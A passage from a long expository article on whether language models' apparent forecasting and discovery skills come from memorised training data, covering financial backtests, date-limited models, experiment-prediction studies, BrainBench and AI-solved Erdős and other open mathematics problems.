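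If R only picks out famous companies or dramatic days, the interaction should persist at least partly after the cutoff, when memory is impossible. But R is tiny and hardly varies after the cutoff, so the estimates are very imprecise. An increase of one standard deviation in this later R raised the signal's effect on returns by 0.058 points, close to the earlier 0.067, with about three times the uncertainty. For investment, the increase was 0.091 points, compared with 0.065 before. The effect lost statistical significance after the cutoff, but the data can't rule out that it stayed the same size.

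P(up) − P(down) also predicted investment in the later data, with a t-statistic of 2.98, which complicates the test because the model can't have remembered those outcomes. Perhaps these tiny probabilities reflect how the model classifies the company. Memory probably still explains part of the earlier pattern, because R falls so sharply at the cutoff, but the test doesn't fully separate memory from a company's fame or a turbulent market.

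Short samples are a problem for anyone who tests models only on later data. It takes about 200 forecasts to reliably tell a forecaster who is right 60% of the time from a coin flip. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had only 17 monthly unemployment figures from after GPT-4o's cutoff. They prove that with so few cases, a real drop in accuracy can easily go unnoticed, and they object to papers that report a good backtest and then add a small later sample as reassurance. Gao and colleagues had 7,568 later headlines, but all from a single year. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) describes live tests as free of contamination, but these tests cover only undecided events, so researchers can't collect results any faster than the events happen.

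Some backtests show little sign of lookahead bias. In *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, Izadyar (2026) gave GPT-4o about 175,000 undated economic announcements, each with the new figure, the previous one and the consensus forecast. The model judged whether each would strengthen or weaken the currency. Buying the currencies with the best recent news and selling those with the worst would have earned a Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility) of more than 0.7.

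Izadyar ran four checks for memory. When he asked the model for the year of each announcement, it was right only 5.6% of the time. GPT-4o also gained no significant advantage over GPT-3.5 in the two years that only GPT-4o's training data covered. The other two checks looked for memories of currency returns and their past relationship with economic indicators, and found nothing that explained the profits. Two years is a short period, and a model may use knowledge it can't date. Still, the result is believable because a line with three numbers contains far fewer clues than a masked earnings call.

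### Models that stop at a given year

The cleanest solution is to train models only on text from before the period they forecast. In *DATEDGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve small models with 1.3 billion parameters each. Each model learned from about 100 billion tokens of text, with a different cutoff year from 2013 to 2024. They sorted web pages by the date a crawler collected them, since a page collected in 2015 can't describe what happened in 2016.

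The examples that teach a model to follow instructions may also leak later information, because people or newer models usually write them. Yan and colleagues had a current model turn each year's web pages into questions and answers, then used a program to reject any that contained words not in the source page, apart from common connecting words.

They then asked the models to classify 61,290 headlines from 2014 to 2024 as good, neutral or bad for a stock. In the version without lookahead, the 2013 model classified the headlines from 2014, the 2014 model classified those from 2015, and so on. In the version with lookahead, the 2024 model classified all of them. The table shows how much the next day's return rose for each one-standard-deviation increase in the signal, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). PIT-4B is a larger family of date-limited models.

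| Model | Without lookahead | With lookahead | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 86% |
| DatedGPT, base | 4.9 | 5.9 | 83% |
| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 91% |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 61% |

For the two models with strong signals, roughly nine tenths of the effect remained when they had no access to future information. A third family, ChronoGPT, predicted returns poorly and showed no gain from lookahead. Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026) similarly found in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* that portfolios built with date-limited models did almost as well as those built with models that had seen later text.

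Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points for the instruction-tuned DatedGPT, which seems to contradict a difference of only 4.7 between 33.0 and 28.3. The two figures measure different things. To get the premium, Yan and colleagues split the 2024 model's signal into the yearly models' signal and the remainder:

return = firm effect + date effect + β₁ · (yearly signal) + β₂ · (2024 signal − yearly signal) + error.

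The 26.4 is β₂ times the standard deviation of the remainder. It is the effect of the disagreement between the models, so it doesn't add to the 28.3 to give the 2024 model 54.7.

A positive premium can also arise without lookahead. If two equally good analysts read the same headlines but made different mistakes, the regression would find a premium for either one, because each opinion adds information to the other. The published coefficients imply a correlation of about 0.56 between the two DatedGPT signals. At that correlation, a 2024 model that did no better than the yearly models would still show a premium of about 19 basis points. The 4.7-point difference is therefore the better guide to inflation, though part of it may come from newer web text being slightly better training material.

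These models are tiny by current standards. Larger models can store more outcomes, so lookahead might add more to their scores, but nobody has tested this by training a frontier-sized model for every year.

### Models that stop before 1931

A more interesting test, at least in principle, is whether a model trained only on very old text can predict discoveries that are now well known. Several groups have built such models. *Introducing talkie* presents one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares several of them on text from before and after their cutoffs. Its own model needs 30% more bits to encode the later text than the earlier text, and talkie needs 41% more. These increases would be expected if the models lack information about the later period, but changes in style and vocabulary would have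 a similar effect.

Information from after a cutoff date is difficult to keep out of old text, because libraries misdate books and later editors add introductions and notes. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model, talkie, had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933 to 1937.

The closest thing to a test on later discoveries comes from GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters. Its developer trained it with reinforcement learning to explain why nineteenth-century physics could not account for observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. According to the model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, this version scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better.

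This result is weak evidence for several reasons. The developer kept the training step that scored highest on the evaluation, which by itself pushes the score up. According to the card for a related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard base model includes some text from after 1900. The version that scored 0.58 seems to start from that base. The questions also reveal a lot, because someone who knows the answer selected the odd results that turned out to matter, which physicists in 1900 had to pick out from many others themselves.

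### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers of science have long argued over a similar question. A theory may predict a result, or its author may already know the result and build the theory to fit it, which philosophers call accommodation. Many people feel that prediction is better evidence, but it's not obvious why the order should matter, since the theory and the result are the same either way.

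John Worrall argues that whether a result supports a theory depends on whether the author used it to construct the theory, not on its date. He calls an unused result "use-novel". Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in 1915 without any free parameter set to match it, so on Worrall's view the old observation supports the theory as well as a new one would. If an author sets a free parameter to fit a result, the fit is guaranteed and doesn't support the underlying theory.

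In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004), Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober treat the advantage of prediction over accommodation, which means fitting a theory to data already known, as a matter of degree. Suppose one person fits a curve to a whole set of measurements, while another fits a curve to half of them and then predicts the rest. The first person may have chosen a complicated curve that follows the random errors in the data and will do badly on new measurements. The second person's success is evidence against such overfitting. But if we know that the first person guarded against it, for instance by penalizing every extra parameter, accommodation can be just as good.

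Of these arguments, Worrall's applies most directly to a model trained on the outcome. Training used the text about Kodak's jump to set the weights, so a correct answer about Kodak is no evidence that the model can forecast. His criterion also explains why the DatedGPT results count as real tests. The returns were years old when Yan and colleagues ran the experiment, but the yearly models were trained without them. By the same reasoning, a finished but unpublished experiment tests a model as well as a future one does.

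Hitchcock and Sober's defense of accommodation doesn't justify trusting the backtest, because it requires some assurance that the fitting method couldn't simply memorize the individual results. A network with 70 billion weights can memorize a great many of them, and there is no standard penalty to subtract from its score to correct for this.

Their reason for distrusting accommodation applies only partly here, though. An overfitted curve makes worse predictions because the errors it has absorbed distort it everywhere. A language model that has stored what happened to Kodak in July 2020 won't necessarily be worse at judging next week's headlines about other companies. Training on the outcome makes the model's score on past headlines useless as evidence of forecasting skill, but the model may still forecast well, as Llama 3.3 apparently did with the headlines of 2024.

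## Predicting the results of experiments before and after publication

Researchers who compare a model's market forecasts before and after its training cutoff are also comparing different market conditions. Experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because scientists often finish a study long before they publish it. At any training cutoff, some results are public and similar ones are still unpublished. If a model's accuracy came from remembering results, it should predict the published ones better. In a test with 70 survey experiments, the model predicted the published results no better than the unpublished ones.

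### Simulated answers to 70 survey experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans. The original researchers had preregistered these experiments, recording their plans in advance. The working paper came out in 2024, and the final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 with Ashokkumar as first author. The final archive contains 469 treatment effects and 119,330 participants, about 1,700 per experiment.

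In an experiment of this kind, some participants might read an argument for a policy while others read nothing, and then everyone rates the policy. The treatment effect is the difference between the groups' average ratings. Hewitt and colleagues predicted this effect by giving GPT-4 a description of an imaginary American, one version of the material and the survey question, and asking how that person would answer. They did this for many imaginary people and averaged the answers for each version. If the simulated average was 4.6 with the argument and 4.2 without it, the predicted effect was 0.4.

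In the working paper, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. For unpublished studies that could not have been in GPT-4's training data, it was 0.90. In the *Nature* version, correlations also stayed high for studies that had not been published or publicly posted by GPT-4's training cutoff.

These correlations are less precise than the number of effects suggests, because each experiment supplies several effects, often from the same participants. If all 476 effects in the working paper were independent, the 95% interval around 0.85 would be about 0.82 to 0.87. If the archive were only as informative as 70 independent effects, it would be about 0.77 to 0.90. So there is no good evidence that GPT-4 did better on unpublished studies, but there is also no sign of the drop expected from memorization.

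Recall of particular results doesn't explain GPT-4's success on the unpublished studies, because those results were in no text it had read. Recall might have added little for the published studies too, because most survey experiments are obscure and models are bad at recalling facts that appear in few documents. GPT-4 was also asked how one imaginary person would answer, not what the study had found, so it might not have used the finding even if it had stored it. Pooled human forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's, so people's general knowledge was apparently enough to predict many of these results.

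The comparison doesn't rule out that GPT-4 was familiar with this kind of experiment. Social scientists have published many studies of how Americans respond to arguments, and GPT-4's training data probably described many of them. An unpublished study of a new message about immigration may differ from earlier ones in little more than the wording. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a model on past experiments improved its predictions for completely unseen studies. Similarly, in the experiments on Olmo 3, practice on some murder mysteries raised accuracy on others.

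### What the correlations depend on

Were the published and unpublished experiments equally hard to predict? They had the same general design, but they may have differed in topic or in how much their effects varied, and the second difference alone can change a correlation. Suppose that each prediction equals the real effect plus an unrelated error. If the real effects have a standard deviation of s and the errors a standard deviation of n, the correlation is

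r = s / √(s² + n²).

s is about 1.61 times n when the correlation is 0.85, and about 2.06 times n when it is 0.90. So if two groups had the same typical error but one group's effects were 28% more spread out, its correlation would be 0.90 when the other's was 0.85.

Differences between the published and unpublished experiments could bias the comparison in either direction. Researchers often leave weak results unpublished, which would make effects in the unpublished group smaller and more alike, and so lower the correlation. In that case, 0.90 would be more impressive than it looks. But a study may also have been unpublished at the cutoff just because it was recent. Comparing errors on experiments matched for topic and effect size would be more convincing than comparing two correlations. Still, the groups would have to differ greatly, and in the right direction, to hide a large benefit from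 memory.

The same formula may help explain a weaker result in the *Nature* version, which also covers 606 effects from 15 megastudies, each testing many treatments at once. Correlations were lower for the megastudies, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. If all the treatments in a megastudy aim at the same outcome, their effects may be similar. Halving the spread of effects would lower a correlation of 0.85 to about 0.63 with no change in the errors. The megastudies may also have been harder to predict.

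A correlation also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size. Predictions of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 for effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a correlation of 1. According to Steve Bickley, a researcher in economics at Queensland University of Technology, GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. Such an overestimate matters little to a campaign choosing between two messages, but a lot to one deciding whether either message is worth paying for. Bickley adds that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones worked better than either alone, and that GPT-4 was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

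### Picking out the real abstract

BrainBench tests predictions in neuroscience, where the evidence ranges from molecules to brain scans. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built it from 200 recent abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. For each abstract, a neuroscientist wrote a second version with a substantially different result, and test-takers pick the real one from the pair. To test a model, Luo and colleagues computed how probable each version was under the model and counted the more probable one as its choice.

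The models averaged 81.4% accuracy and the 171 human experts 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The 20% of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise reached only 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as far larger ones.

Luo and colleagues used the zlib ratio, the compression-based score, to check whether models had memorized the BrainBench abstracts. The Gettysburg Address, which surely appears many times in the training data, showed signs of memorization, and the abstracts didn't. But this check is too weak to show that the abstracts weren't in the training data. For some models, Luo and colleagues knew exactly which articles were in the training data, and the scores for those articles overlapped heavily with the scores for other articles. They suggest, perhaps rightly, that models store scientific articles as general patterns instead of word for word.

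Luo and colleagues' other check is more persuasive. An article from January 2023 is more likely than one from October to have had a draft online before a model's cutoff, so if models had seen such drafts, they should do better on the January articles. Luo and colleagues found no such advantage for earlier articles, but with around 20 abstracts a month, they could have missed a small one.

Leaked results therefore probably don't explain the 81%. It's less clear that the models were predicting experiments the way a scientist would. They did much worse when they saw only the sentences that contained the result, which shows they were using the background and methods too. But authors write an abstract after they know what they found, and they choose background that leads up to it. An abstract that opens with the benefits of sleep for memory will probably report another benefit. Background chosen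 this way contains clues that nobody would have before the experiment, and a model trained on millions of abstracts may be better than a neuroscientist at noticing them.

Two other findings fit this reading. The abstracts that were difficult for one model were mostly difficult for the others, with an average correlation of 0.75, but the average correlation between models and people was only 0.15. And *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that a model with 124 million parameters, trained on scientific text running backward, matched the human experts. A model with 774 million parameters beat them. Models that small can't have memorized much, and it's hard to believe that greater knowledge of neuroscience, in any ordinary sense, explains their performance. They presumably learned which results tend to go with which openings.

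Luo and colleagues also trained Mistral-7B further on neuroscience articles from 2002 to 2022, and its score improved. The test articles were published later, so the gain most likely came from greater familiarity with the field.

### Economics studies released in 2026

Forecasts based on the researchers' original plan avoid the hindsight in abstracts. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans that economists had registered before reporting any results. Nearly all the studies were randomized experiments. For each question, the models forecast the size of an effect without access to search, such as how much a pricing change would alter the probability that a shop visitor buys something.

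Vivalt used papers whose findings first became public in 2026. She divided each effect by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome to put them all on one scale, then averaged the squared errors within each paper and across papers. The table compares six models on the same 862 questions, from 21 papers released in May 2026 or later. For Opus 4.6, the table shows the date its training data ended.

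| Forecast | Model's stated cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | | 0.0400 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that from always guessing the average effect in the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 SD, compared with 0.082 SD for that guess. Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments themselves, which measure the true effect imprecisely because they have a limited number of participants. To remove this part, Vivalt subtracted each result's squared standard error from the squared forecast error. On the 538 questions where this was possible, GPT-6 Astra's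 squared error fell from 0.0236 to 0.0145, so chance variation in the experiments accounted for an estimated two fifths of it, or slightly less.

The newer models also seem better than GPT-4 at judging the size of effects. Vivalt fitted a line through the forecasts and results. For the three newest models, a forecast 0.10 SD higher went with a result about 0.09 SD higher. If a model doubled every effect, the result would be 0.05 SD higher. The comparison with GPT-4 is indirect, since the experiments were different and Vivalt asked the models for the effects themselves instead of having them simulate participants.

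The results could have leaked before publication, because economists present findings at seminars and mention them on their websites long before a paper comes out. Vivalt searched for such disclosures and excluded any paper for which she found one. She also asked the models whether they recalled each result. They reported recalling results from some of the excluded papers but from none of those she kept, which suggests that the question can detect at least some leaks. She then removed the papers whose results each model had forecast most accurately, up to half of the total, and the models still beat the average-effect guess on the rest.

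If results had been circulating before publication, the models in the table with later cutoffs should have done clearly better. But Opus 4.6, whose training data ended about nine months before the first of these papers, did as well as Opus 4.8 and slightly better than Fable 5. GPT-5.1 did worse, but it's a weaker model in general, so its earlier cutoff may not be the reason.

Vivalt had no matching group of results from before the cutoffs, so her study can't show whether accuracy falls on new results. It does measure how accurate the models are on results that nobody had made public, which is more useful. However, she selected the 1,459 questions in her full sample from an initial 14,103. She could keep a question only if the finished paper reported a closely matching result that she could convert to the common scale. She also favored studies with detailed plans, and models tended to forecast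 better when a study's description was longer.

Vivalt questions how much economics gains from studies that barely change what people already expected, given how well models can forecast results. On that view, the models succeed partly because most new experiments closely resemble old ones.

### A new result and a new kind of question

A result can be new even when the question is routine. The hundredth study of whether reminders make people pay on time has a new result, but a forecaster can rely on the 99 earlier ones. The newer the kind of question, the fewer earlier results a forecaster can use, and those few may be misleading.

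The clearest failure to predict new data is in *ChatGPT as Research Scientist*, where Lehr, Caliskan and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to predict how attitudes vary across 34 countries and compared the predictions with data from 2.3 million people. The paper that first published these country averages went online after the models' training cutoff.

The data covered attitudes toward sexuality and age, and stereotypes linking men with science and women with the liberal arts. Each had an explicit measure, based on what people say about themselves, and an implicit measure, usually based on how quickly they pair words or images. For example, someone may report feeling equally positive about gay and straight people but be quicker to pair "good" with "straight" than with "gay". The table gives the average correlation between GPT-4's predictions and the real country averages.

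| Subject | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Sexuality | 0.714 | 0.152 |
| Age | −0.395 | −0.120 |
| Gender and science | −0.192 | −0.067 |

Lehr and colleagues conclude that neither model could predict new results absent from its training data. Their table of results doesn't quite support this, because GPT-4 predicted the explicit sexuality averages well, and these were just as new as the others. The newness of the results therefore can't explain why some predictions in this dataset succeeded and others failed.

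The amount of related text is a better explanation. Lehr and colleagues found 2,710 results on Google Scholar for "Sexuality Attitudes" and only 26 for "Implicit Sexuality Attitudes". Web searches and counts of phrases in books also suggested that people write more about attitudes toward sexuality than about the other two subjects. A model trained on text about laws, religion and opinion polls in many countries can give a good estimate of where people report more hostility toward gay people, even if this survey wasn't in its training data.

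GPT-4 failed to predict implicit attitudes about sexuality because it ranked countries in nearly the same order for implicit and explicit attitudes. Its predictions of the two had an average correlation of 0.952, about as high as the correlation between repeated predictions of the same thing. In the real data, explicit and implicit attitudes aren't strongly related across countries, so one ranking couldn't fit both. A reader who saw only the implicit predictions would have had no warning, since they were consistent and presumably looked plausible.

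Model weakness doesn't fully explain the contrast with the survey experiments. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3.5's forecasts for a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions had a correlation of 0.07 with the results. GPT-4's had a correlation of 0.89, about the same as the pooled forecasts of 119 experts. GPT-3.5 may have been too weak for this sort of task, but GPT-4 succeeded on both this study and the 70 survey experiments, and still failed on most of the country data.

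Other differences could still matter. Ranking countries is a different task from predicting how a message affects Americans, and Lehr and colleagues asked for the country figures directly instead of simulating participants. If countries differ less in their attitudes toward age than toward sexuality, the correlations for age would be lower for that reason too. With only 34 countries, a correlation of 0.152 is compatible with true values from about −0.20 to 0.47, so GPT-4 may have had a slight ability to predict implicit sexuality attitudes.

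GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one might reach better answers by reasoning. But giving a current model the same questions wouldn't settle this, because the country averages have been online for more than two years and are probably in its training data.

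## Open mathematical problems whose solutions already existed

Many of the "open" mathematical problems that models answered in 2025 and early 2026 already had published solutions. Researchers who use open problems to test models on undocumented claims therefore need to establish that the problems are unsolved, which is difficult. Mathematics otherwise seems well suited to these tests, because people can check a proof as soon as it is written, whereas a forecast about an experiment has to wait for data.

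### Checking a proof without an answer key

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write proofs that a computer can check. Each step has to follow from definitions, axioms or earlier results, and a small program called the kernel tests whether it does. The kernel can do this without a copy of the right answer. Because the kernel may have bugs, Lean's developers recommend also running each proof through several independent checkers, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains.

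On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's model Claude, and he published no version for people to read. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, which is probably more Lean than people have ever written, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

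Other mathematicians confirmed the proof within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks:

1. Experts had carefully vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two comparison programs confirmed that the code proves exactly the statement in Mathlib.
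4. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including two that come with proofs of their own reliability.

The proof checker verified the argument without anyone having to understand it or find it in a book. But a proof checker can't determine whether a formal statement captures the intended question, which is why the first check needed experts. It also can't determine whether the same proof was published forty years earlier.

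### What "open" means on a list of problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left many unsolved problems, and in 2023 Thomas Bloom launched a website to collect them. In early 2026 it listed 1,179 problems, 483 of them marked as solved. "Open" on this site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and failed to find one, according to a definition quoted in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026).

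A literature search can easily miss a solution, because the person who wrote it may not have known about the problem. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to Erdős problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem. The answer to problem 333 follows from a theorem that Erdős had published with a colleague before he asked the question.

In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that "GPT-5 found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, GPT-5 had found solutions that were already in the literature, and Weil deleted the post. The finds were useful because the website that catalogues Erdős problems had listed all ten as open. But they are evidence that GPT-5 can search the literature well, which doesn't help with a claim that nobody has written down.

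### What happened to 700 open problems

In December 2025, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities ran the research agent Aletheia on all 700 problems then marked open on the list. Aletheia, which is built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, checks its own proofs in ordinary language. It returned 212 answers as possibly correct. The mathematicians on the team found 12 of these too ambiguous to grade and sorted the other 200.

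| Result | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a question that Erdős didn't mean | 50 |
| Correct, and Aletheia had identified a published solution | 5 |
| Correct, and people later found an earlier solution | 4 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

Of the 200 answers, 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of those solved the intended problem. Most of the other 50 used a definition other than the intended one. The team hadn't given Aletheia the website's conventions, so it often interpreted a technical term in a different but legitimate sense, which commonly made the problem trivial. In other cases the website or Erdős had left something out. Aletheia gave a correct and non-trivial solution to problem 75 as listed, but outside experts pointed out that Erdős's wording was faulty. A proof checker would have accepted a formal version of any of these 50 answers.

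Without a proof checker, mathematicians could disagree even about whether an answer was correct. Five of them graded Aletheia's first answer to problem 1051. Four accepted it, but the fifth objected that Aletheia had called an important step standard without justifying that step. The five never agreed, and the paper uses an answer from another run instead.

### Problem 397 and a contest from 2012

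One of the 13 correct answers concerns central binomial coefficients. The kth one, written C(k), is the number of ways to choose k things from 2k. For example, C(2) is 6, C(3) is 20 and C(4) is 70. Erdős asked whether only finitely many pairs of different sets of these numbers have the same product.

Aletheia showed that there are infinitely many. For every k from 3 upward,

C(k) · C(2k − 2) · C(8k² − 8k + 2) = C(k − 1) · C(2k) · C(8k² − 8k + 1).

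With k = 3, this becomes C(3) · C(4) · C(50) = C(2) · C(6) · C(49). Checking it doesn't require computing C(49) or C(50), because C(n) is always 2(2n − 1)/n times C(n − 1). C(50) is therefore 3.96 times C(49), and dividing both sides by C(49) leaves 20 × 70 × 3.96 on the left and 6 × 924 on the right, which both equal 5,544. The same kind of cancellation proves the formula for every k.

A reader with a calculator can confirm this example without knowing its history. GPT-5.2 Pro, working with a proof system called Aristotle, later found the same solution independently. Then somebody noticed that the problem was essentially a question from the 2012 test to select China's International Mathematical Olympiad team, and one person on a web forum about the contest had called it "too easy".

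The models quite possibly remembered the contest solution, since it was on a public forum. But two systems could also have found the same identity because it's the natural one to try. Feng and colleagues searched Aletheia's logs and found no sign that it had copied the solution from a source during the run, though the logs can't rule out that Gemini had learned it in training.

### "Subconscious plagiarism"

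Feng and colleagues call that possibility "subconscious plagiarism", meaning that a model reproduces something it learned in training without crediting the source. They consider it very likely for problem 1089, which is to find the smallest number of points in d-dimensional space that guarantees at least n different distances between them. Aletheia showed that for n ≥ 2, this number divided by dⁿ⁻¹ approaches 1/(n − 1)! as d grows. For instance, you need about d²/2 points to guarantee three distances.

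Bannai and Bannai had settled the question in a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had asked it. Aletheia's logs contain no record of it opening that paper, but they contain many references to the 1983 sequel, which Aletheia's proof cites for half of the argument. This strongly suggests that the model was already familiar with this literature, though it could have worked out the rest from the sequel alone.

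Problem 935 is a counterexample. After the paper first appeared, Wouter van Doorn pointed out that Aletheia's construction matched one he had posted on November 20, 2025, in a comment on a different problem's page. The comment was posted after the base model's training cutoff, and the logs show that Aletheia hadn't opened the page. The solution was therefore documented but not familiar to Aletheia, which probably reached it because the ingredients are standard. Feng and colleagues put the argument at the level of a graduate exercise.

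An earlier solution in the literature doesn't prove that a model relied on it. A model's solution to problem 281 differed from the published one, which makes it less likely that the model recalled it.

### Why the number of new results kept falling

Feng and colleagues at one stage counted nine new solutions, but the number fell to four as they searched the literature, consulted outside experts and published the results. It fell each time because someone found an earlier solution or recognized a connection to one, not because a proof was wrong. Searching for earlier solutions and working out each problem's intended meaning took longer than any other step.

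A literature search can't prove that a result is new, so further searching can only lower the count of new results. Feng and colleagues therefore call their classification an upper bound on novelty. They find it plausible that people had also discovered the remaining four results years ago and never published them because they seemed unimportant. Even then, the results would be good tests of a model, since an unpublished proof can't be in its training data.

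Problems with overlooked solutions will be common among a model's successes even if they are rare on the list. Suppose that 30 of the 700 problems have overlooked solutions, and that a model solves 30% of these but only 0.6% of the other 670. It would then solve nine problems with published solutions and four without, as Aletheia did. Problems with overlooked solutions would make up 4% of the list but 69% of the successes. The true number of such problems is unknown, so nobody can compare Aletheia's success rates on problems with and without published solutions.

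The higher rate on problems with overlooked solutions doesn't have to come from memory, because a problem that somebody solved in passing is probably easy. Feng and colleagues think the problems that Aletheia solved had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. Their experts judged that none of the four new solutions would make a research paper by itself, and that some are student exercises given what is already known. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested to Scientific American that people may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed.

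### Recently solved problems, with and without the web

Researchers can avoid uncertainty about whether a problem is really open by using problems whose first known solution is very recent. *OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were open at the start of 2026 and have since been solved. The researchers tested seven AI agents on 40 of these, chosen mainly because they were important and the researchers had been able to verify their solutions. Agents had one attempt of up to three hours at each problem, and had to submit a Lean proof that two independent checkers accepted.

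Each agent tried the problems in three settings: closed-book, with search limited to material from before January 6, 2026 (about a week before the earliest solution), and with the live web, where the solutions were available.

When Yao and colleagues let the agents stop at any time, the Claude and GPT agents typically quit within about four minutes, and no agent solved more than three problems closed-book. In a second round, the researchers kept telling the agents to continue until time ran out or the agents stopped making any effort. The table gives the results of that second round. The third column leaves out problems whose solutions the model might have seen, as explained below.

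| Model | Closed-book, of 40 | Closed-book, after exclusions | Live web, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-sol | 7 | 4 of 15 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4 | 3 of 30 | 24 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 3 of 33 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | 1 of 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6-luna | 2 | 2 of 15 | 16 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 of 16 | 13 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 0 of 19 | 2 |

Over both rounds, agents with the live web succeeded 181 times, and in 167 of those cases the agent had first fetched a page with a known solution. Some of those agents might have succeeded anyway, but not many, since the same number of closed-book attempts produced only 28 successes. Erdős problem 152, a typical case, had had a public Lean proof since April 2026. Agents solved it in none of 28 attempts without the live web and in 11 of 14 with it, each time after opening the problem's page or a forum thread that linked to the proof.

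Access to older literature didn't help the agents, which succeeded 25 times with it and 28 times without. This is some evidence that the problems really were unsolved before 2026. But Yao and colleagues had to drop one problem from an earlier version of the collection because its answer was already in the literature. They also gave the agents ten problems that they believed were still open, and in three live-web runs the checkers accepted a proof of one of them. They report that no agent solved any problem that lacked a published solution, so at least one of the ten apparently had a solution they had missed.

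### How much the closed-book scores show

A score of seven out of 40 probably understates what current AI can do on such problems. Yao and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable. They also counted only proofs written in Lean, not correct proofs in English. This requirement is a real obstacle, because even with the live web the best agent failed on 13 problems, although 34 of the 40 had public Lean proofs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also went from no closed-book successes to four just because the researchers told it to keep going.

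The three-hour limit may matter less for a stronger model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's results of October 2026, discussed below, each took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. But that average covers only published results, and hours of computing aren't directly comparable with hours on the clock.

The exclusions are harder to judge. For each model, Yao and colleagues removed problems whose solutions had appeared by its training cutoff. They also removed any problem that a model from the same company had solved, arguing that the later model has in effect seen the answer. This is sensible, since a company may train a new model on an older one's proofs before anyone else reads them. But an older model's success doesn't mean that a newer one was trained on its proof. OpenAI's models supplied the main ideas for 21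 of the 40 problems, and the exclusions leave only 15 for testing GPT-6.1-sol. Because the second rule removes problems that OpenAI's models had already solved, those 15 are presumably tilted toward problems those models had failed to solve or hadn't tried.

In the second round, the agents succeeded in six of 147 closed-book attempts on the excluded problems, compared with 13 of 133 on the rest. If exposure had helped much, they should have done better on the excluded problems. But the two groups weren't equally hard, so this doesn't show that exposure was useless. Three problems that people had solved with short constructions account for 44 of the 53 successes without the live web, and the solutions to all three appeared in September 2026, after most of the models' cutoffs.

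The collection itself contains better evidence of what AI can do. The published solutions to 27 of the 40 problems credit AI systems, mostly from OpenAI, with the key mathematics, so these systems solved about two thirds of the problems before any solution was public. That fraction isn't a success rate, because the collection includes only solved problems.

### New proofs in 2026

GPT-5.2 Pro solved Problem 728, one of the early successes. As of February 2026, Feng and colleagues listed it among the results for which nobody had found an earlier solution. Kevin Barreto, a co-author of their paper who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work and seems to draw on Carl Pomerance's.

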